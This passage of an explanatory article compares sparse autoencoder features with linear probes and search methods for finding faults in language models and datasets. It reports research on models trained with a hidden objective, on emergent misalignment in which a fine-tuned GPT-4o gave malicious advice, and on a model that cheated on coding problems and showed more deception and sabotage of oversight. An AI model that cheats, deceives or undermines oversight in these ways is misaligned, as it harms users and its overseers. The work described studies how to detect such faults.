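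In another dataset, the task was to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text. A feature that was mostly active on punctuation had an AUC of 0.82, meaning it would rank a random ChatGPT text above a random human one 82% of the time. It did so because of an accident of formatting in the dataset, where ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human texts in a space. Here too, the researchers could get the same result without an autoencoder. They ran a logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it was most active on punctuation. This simpler method still relies on top-activating examples, but uses them to explain a classifier instead of a feature.

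Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found a similar flaw while preparing a test with harmful and harmless requests. One of the features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks, because the harmful requests were all instructions while some of the harmless ones were questions. The researchers suspect they might never have noticed this with linear classifiers alone, though they think looking at a classifier's top-activating examples would probably have revealed it too.

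These faults are in the datasets, so any model trained on the data might pick them up. Smith and colleagues point out that a developer could use one model's features to search a dataset before training another model on it.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Finding a fault in a model's behaviour is harder to test, because researchers usually don't know what faults there are to find. Anthropic got around this in a 2025 auditing exercise by training a language model to have a hidden objective, which teams then tried to discover. Since the organisers knew the answer, they could tell whether a team had found the real fault or just a plausible one.

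Sam Marks, who worked on the exercise, lists it among the tasks where sparse autoencoders at first seemed the best tool but a simpler method later did well. Here the simpler method was semantic search, which finds passages by meaning even if the wording differs. Marks mainly concludes that training data are easier to understand without looking inside the model than he had realised, and that fewer tasks than expected require looking inside it.

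That conclusion applies only to people who have the training data. Someone who has only a model's weights can inspect its features but can't search its data. A deliberately planted objective may also leave clearer traces in the data than an accidental fault, which would make the search unusually easy.

### Features in broadly misaligned models

At OpenAI, researchers studied a fault they had already seen but couldn't explain, the emergent misalignment of GPT-4o after narrow fine-tuning. A version trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the model's middle layer:

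1. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.
2. They took the top 1,000 features and, one at a time, added a multiple of each feature's direction to the original model's activations.
3. They kept the ten features that made the answers most malicious while leaving no more than 10% of them incoherent.
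4. They read the texts that most activated these ten features to work out what they stood for.

The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were active on sarcasm or satire. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original model malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less malicious. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Imitating one makes bad car advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens the imitation, including the character's other behaviour.

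The same feature might also work as an early warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The score rose only when 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data were bad. This is promising, but a rise in a model that never misbehaves would be a false alarm. A better example is a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. It also scored 0% on the main test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

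Reading the output of some of these models would have given a clue to the misalignment. OpenAI's reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in the misaligned ones this text sometimes included taking on a "bad boy" persona. The repair didn't require the autoencoder either, since further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the autoencoder than with simpler ways of finding directions, but this is an impression from doing the work that they didn't test with a measured comparison.

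The researchers also describe their case as fairly easy. They knew about the misbehaviour in advance, could provoke it reliably, and only had to compare the model before and after a short round of fine-tuning. To see what would happen without that knowledge, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, so someone willing to inspect about 100 features might have spotted them. But to test whether those features caused anything, the researchers still needed to know which behaviour to measure.

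A feature found by studying misaligned models might describe the change without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona from a model before any misaligned version of it exists. It also compares the persona's effects with those of random controls, because adding almost any large direction to a model's activations can disturb its answers.

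### Sparse features compared with linear probes

When developers already know which fault they are looking for, they can train a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes

s = w · a + b

where a is the activation vector and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. A positive score means that the property is present. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activations (1.5, 0.5) score 1.5 and (0.5, 1) score −1.

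A sparse probe works the same way but uses the activations of only a few autoencoder features. If one feature matches the property being classified exactly, the probe can use that feature alone. Smith and colleagues expected sparse probes to work better on unfamiliar inputs, because a classifier that uses only a few relevant concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental clues.

They tested this on Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. The probes had to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful, even if the request included a jailbreak, a passage meant to get around the model's refusals. Some harmless requests included harmful text but asked only for something like its word count. The final test used different sources of requests, different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

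The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and about 0.999 on new ones. Single features did much worse. Probes with around 20 features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar requests but worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the real activations, its AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on new ones. After seeing these results and those of other groups, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still considered them useful for some purposes. The comparison slightly favored the linear probe, because the researchers had first used features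 to remove accidental clues, such as the question marks, that the probe might otherwise have learned.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a broader comparison, on 113 datasets. The researchers asked whether someone who already had several ordinary kinds of probe would benefit from adding sparse ones. For each dataset, they chose the probe that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including sparse probes slightly lowered the average performance. Including them also didn't help when there were few examples or one label was rare. Validation data would be misleading with wrong labels or unfamiliar inputs, so the researchers compared the two kinds of probe directly in those cases, and sparse probes again had no overall advantage.

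A sparse probe can fail on text in another language. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC dropped to 0.64 because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Its label might well have been "mentions of living rooms", which is accurate for English but would mislead anyone who expected the feature to detect the idea in every language.

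A weak baseline could also make sparse probes look much better than they were. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of a text, sparse probes beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of datasets. When the sparse probes could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the researchers also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from the whole text. A forum post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising results for autoencoders disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

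### Known faults and unknown ones

Linear probes have an advantage in these tests because they are trained on examples of the property they have to detect, while autoencoders are trained without information about which properties will matter later. But developers can't train a probe to detect an unknown fault, because they have no labelled examples of it. They can still look through a list of an autoencoder's features, which is how Smith and colleagues found the question marks. Probes can sometimes reveal unknown faults by accident, as happened when the probe trained to recognise ChatGPT's writing revealed the problem with full stops.

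Marks therefore disputes what the probing results show about autoencoders. He argues that sparse probes might fail to beat linear ones even if an autoencoder split the activations perfectly into concepts that people understand. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that may be false. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a gap this large is still evidence against autoencoders. Either harmful intent isn't one of the model's own concepts, or the autoencoder failed to find it, and either way the features are of little use for a task that matters.

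Both positions are reasonable, but probing is a doubtful way to choose between them, because Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random autoencoders that did nearly as well as ordinary ones on a similar test.

Marks also thinks people overestimate the importance of unknown faults, which he guesses account for only about 35% of the value of looking inside models. He expects more from cases where developers know about a fault but have no data to train it away. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on their gender. A developer would need biographies labelled by gender to train a probe for it, but with a sparse autoencoder she can read the features' labels and switch off those that refer to gender.

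In this example, deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but expects features to be more useful when there is no list of words to delete. Another participant in the discussion doubted that developers would often be in this position, because they could spend the same effort collecting the missing data.
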